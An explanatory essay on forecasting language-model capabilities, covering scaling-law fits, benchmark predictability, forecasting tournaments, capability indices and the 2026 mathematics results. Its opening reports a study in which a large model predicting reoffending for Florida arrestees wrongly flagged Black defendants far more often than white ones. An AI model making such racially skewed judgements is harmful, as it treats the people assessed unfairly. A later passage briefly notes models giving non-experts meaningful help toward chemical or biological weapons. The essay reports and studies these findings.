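A developer who looks only at a language model's loss can miss a harmful ability, or miss that the model is unfair. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues gave models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. They chose this task because they believe nobody should use a language model for it. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring program, was right 66% of the time. When the descriptions mentioned race, the largest model's rate of wrongly predicting a new offence was 2.21 times as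 high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

Some unwanted behaviour does follow a smooth trend. In the same study, the average toxicity of the models' text rose steadily with size, so a developer could have estimated it for a larger model. But the average doesn't show how a model will answer a particular request. When the researchers asked an assistant to say something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong.

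### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes successful forecasts of loss and a benchmark score. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very closely predicted the model's final loss on internal program code that was not in the training text. It did this by fitting a power law with a constant term for the minimum loss to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and it used no partial results from GPT-4.

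OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It measured how often each model solved a problem over many attempts and fitted the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = α · C^−k

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. If a small model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the left side is 4.6. If a thousandfold increase in compute divides that by four, the pass rate becomes 32%. A test with one attempt per problem would probably have given the small model a score of zero and hidden the trend.

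OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecasts, registered before training finished, were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method needs problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once. It therefore can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that all smaller models fail, which is the case that matters most for emergent abilities.

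On Hindsight Neglect, the betting task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse. OpenAI gave this as an example of abilities that remain hard to predict.

### From compute to loss to score

A common way to predict a benchmark score has two steps. Researchers first use small models to predict the loss on the task, usually on the correct answers, for a given number of parameters and training tokens. They then convert this loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

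score = b + a / (1 + exp(k · (L − L₀)))

Here L is the predicted loss, b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score the curve approaches, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. On a four-option test with b = 25%, a = 75%, k = 5 and L₀ = 1, the formula gives:

| Loss on the task | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 26% |
| 1.4 | 34% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 91% |

Each step lowers the loss by the same amount, but the score rises by 8 points, then 29, then 28. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about 9 points. If all the small models are on the flat part of the curve, their scores are little help in predicting where the steep part begins.

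*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) reports that the two steps together gave an average error of 3.8 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 for one with 13 billion. On four tasks, including MMLU, the error was below 2 points. Predicting the score from parameters and tokens without first predicting the loss gave average errors of more than 30 points.

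Multiple-choice tests pose another problem, because a score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model might raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% while raising that of one wrong answer from 10% to 40%. Its loss on the right answer falls, but it chooses the wrong one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are hard to predict, since a forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change.

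### A shared ability scale for public models

The two-step method requires a series of similar models, which few researchers can afford to train. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing public models instead:

1. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.
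2. They looked for weighted combinations of these scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%.
3. They checked how these ability scores relate to compute. Within a family, the main ability score rose by about the same amount for every doubling of compute. Some families got more ability from the same compute than others.
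4. For each new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve that turns the three ability scores into a task score. They used only the weaker models for the fit and then predicted the results of the stronger ones.

The tasks included four that Wei's team had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. With dozens of models instead of about five, the apparent jumps also turned out to be steep but smooth curves.

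Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The curves predicted the newer models' performance well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because the researchers could not have adjusted the curves to match those models. The researchers also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's average score on tests of AI agents, and programming ability was especially useful for this prediction.

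The method still needs some models that do slightly better than chance on the task. It also predicts one score from others, so for a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster must first estimate its ability scores from its compute. That estimate will be wrong if the developer has found a better training method.

### Revealing a coming jump by fine-tuning

When every existing model scores no better than chance on a task when prompted, the scores show no trend from which to predict how later models will do. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) obtained a trend by fine-tuning models on examples of the task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models, those with a higher pretraining loss, score above chance, and training on more examples extends this to still weaker models.

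Snell and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples. For each number they estimated the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, and fitted

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

where D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which the rise begins, and k, α and c are fitted constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is a forecast of the loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

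The researchers checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much more compute the first successful model needed than the most capable model on which a successful forecast was based.

| Task | Additional compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
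| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. Snell and colleagues also used their method to predict when Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They estimated that this would happen at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which would require about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). That 0.15 difference is only slightly larger than the permitted error, yet it corresponds to a model more than four times the size. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because doing so would require a larger model trained on the same text as Llama 2.

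When Snell and colleagues scored the probability of the right answer, performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA still rose abruptly, as in Du's experiments, so changing the metric would not have removed the need for their method. They don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability that is already there. They suspect the method will work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. At best, it predicted results across about a fourfold increase in compute, far less than the thousandfold increase in OpenAI's coding forecast, where the smaller models could already solve the problems.

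### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

Studies that report a successful forecast may have chosen favourable tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They counted a task as predictable if its scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell, and only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

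Small changes in method could affect whether scores followed a clear trend. When two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve for one group but rose and fell for the other, which gave the models fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models' losses were too similar, but a wider range of models did show a trend.

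The relationship between loss and test scores also depended on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on two different collections of text scored the same on HellaSwag when they had equal loss on general web pages. When they had equal loss on program code, the models trained on one collection scored much higher. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, switching from one measure of loss to the other reversed which collection gave better scores.

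Lourie and colleagues got the 39% figure by testing one simple type of curve on existing results, so it is not a general limit on prediction. A different method might predict a task whose scores stay flat and then rise, and differences between random seeds may have hidden some trends. But the result means that a developer can't assume a benchmark will follow a smooth curve without checking. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing the loss of different designs.

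### New methods in 2026

One way to predict irregular trends is to assume no particular curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on 144 training histories of language models. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities the language model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. The individual probabilities matter because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens.

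On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true loss at each later point. The true score fell within the network's 80% range 77.6% of the time, so its ranges were nearly right. The network worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned from models of 1 billion or fewer. But it predicts how a training run already under way will continue, so it can't forecast the scores of a larger model that nobody has started to train.

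In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) assess models using tasks that they still fail. They give a model a worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps well. On difficult tests, rankings of 18 reasoning models based on such measures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general web text. The measures also roughly halved the error in predicting a model's scores later in training, after up to 18 times as much compute. The method requires a solution already written by a person or another model.

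Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how high a score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. From thousands of public models, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. For 10²⁴ FLOP, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

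Zhang and colleagues fitted these limits to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The limit for mathematics kept rising as developers got higher scores from the same pretraining compute. The test periods were only about three months long, so even the stable limits may not hold for years. Post-training also raised scores most in mathematics and instruction-following, which suggests that forecasts from pretraining compute are least reliable for the abilities that post-training improves most.

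### Human forecasts and what happened

Human forecasters can take new methods and companies' plans into account, but they have often been wrong too. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a tournament in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June 2022 and the three following years. He published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

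| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the tournament began. The forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected even such fast progress. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell far into the tails of the forecast distributions, so the forecasters were also much too confident.

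Some of this was bad luck. The MATH result came out on the day the forecast was due, and one day later it would not have counted. The tournament's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt paid a separate group with a good record, which had no such limit, to predict the score for 2026, and the 2022 score was already above the 75th percentile of that group's forecast. A commenter noted that only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been tested on MATH when the forecasts were made, and without chain-of-thought prompting. With so few methods tried, low scores were weak evidence that the problems would stay hard.

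Steinhardt's forecasts were more accurate the next year. The 2023 result for MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result for MMLU at the 66th, both close to the middle.

By 2025 a larger group of forecasters was often close to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

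| Question | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
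| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated software repairs and public concern, and underestimated cybersecurity, computer use and revenue. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open. Some forecasters had expected companies to withhold high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, because they might attract scrutiny. The revenue forecasts started from an out-of-date figure, but Epoch AI calculated that they would still have been too low with the correct one.

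The survey's median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. One event can't show that 30% was too low. But many forecasters wrote that they did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, and they were wrong on this important point.

The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence answered the same survey, with forecasts that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The blogger's predictions for 2026 were too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too low by early March. The blogger had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the time of the review, that prediction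 seemed to have been wrong, although the case was less clear than the blogger had first thought.

### Trends across many tests

Averages over many tests change more steadily than individual scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, somewhat like the overall ability score in Ruan's analysis. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning model came out. Other models had gained about 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended the existing trend in early 2024 would have underestimated progress over the next two years, because a new kind of post-training sped it up.

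A new record soon exceeded even the faster trend of 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. At the trend's rate, a five-point gain would take more than four months.

A single number also hides differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when Epoch AI graded both by hand on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026).

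The research organization METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and have reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks whose answers can be checked.

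A small error in such a growth rate soon produces a large error in the forecast. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. This helps explain how a forecast for the whole of 2026 could look too low by March. The trend describes success on half of a particular set of tasks, so it can't show which tasks a model will fail or what it will do when it fails.

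### The mathematics results of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. The 32 included the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof by computer.

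Neither the index nor the time horizons could have shown which problems would be solved, or when. A benchmark like FrontierMath needs questions with known answers, so it leaves out every unsolved problem. Forecasters predicted its 2025 score to within a point, but that forecast did not cover any of these proofs. Time horizons are equally hard to apply, because nobody knows how long a skilled person would need to solve an unsolved problem. Patel's method can't be used either, because there is no solution to give the model.

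Research also differs from a benchmark because a mathematician needs only one correct proof, which a computer can check. Even a model that almost always fails on a single attempt can be likely to find a proof over thousands of attempts. A small improvement in average reliability can therefore be enough for a model to solve a problem, even if its benchmark score barely changes. People can also guide the work, as Alpöge did.

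According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that the resulting manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. Even someone who had predicted that percentage exactly would not have known which problems those would be. djbinder tested the common expectation that AI would mostly find counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

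In *An Alien Mind*, published a month before the manuscripts, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could probably improve its models' mathematical research by concentrating on it, but was giving priority to automating AI research and alignment. He described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and said they become harder to interpret as the models become more capable. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and Pachocki thought researchers were unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.
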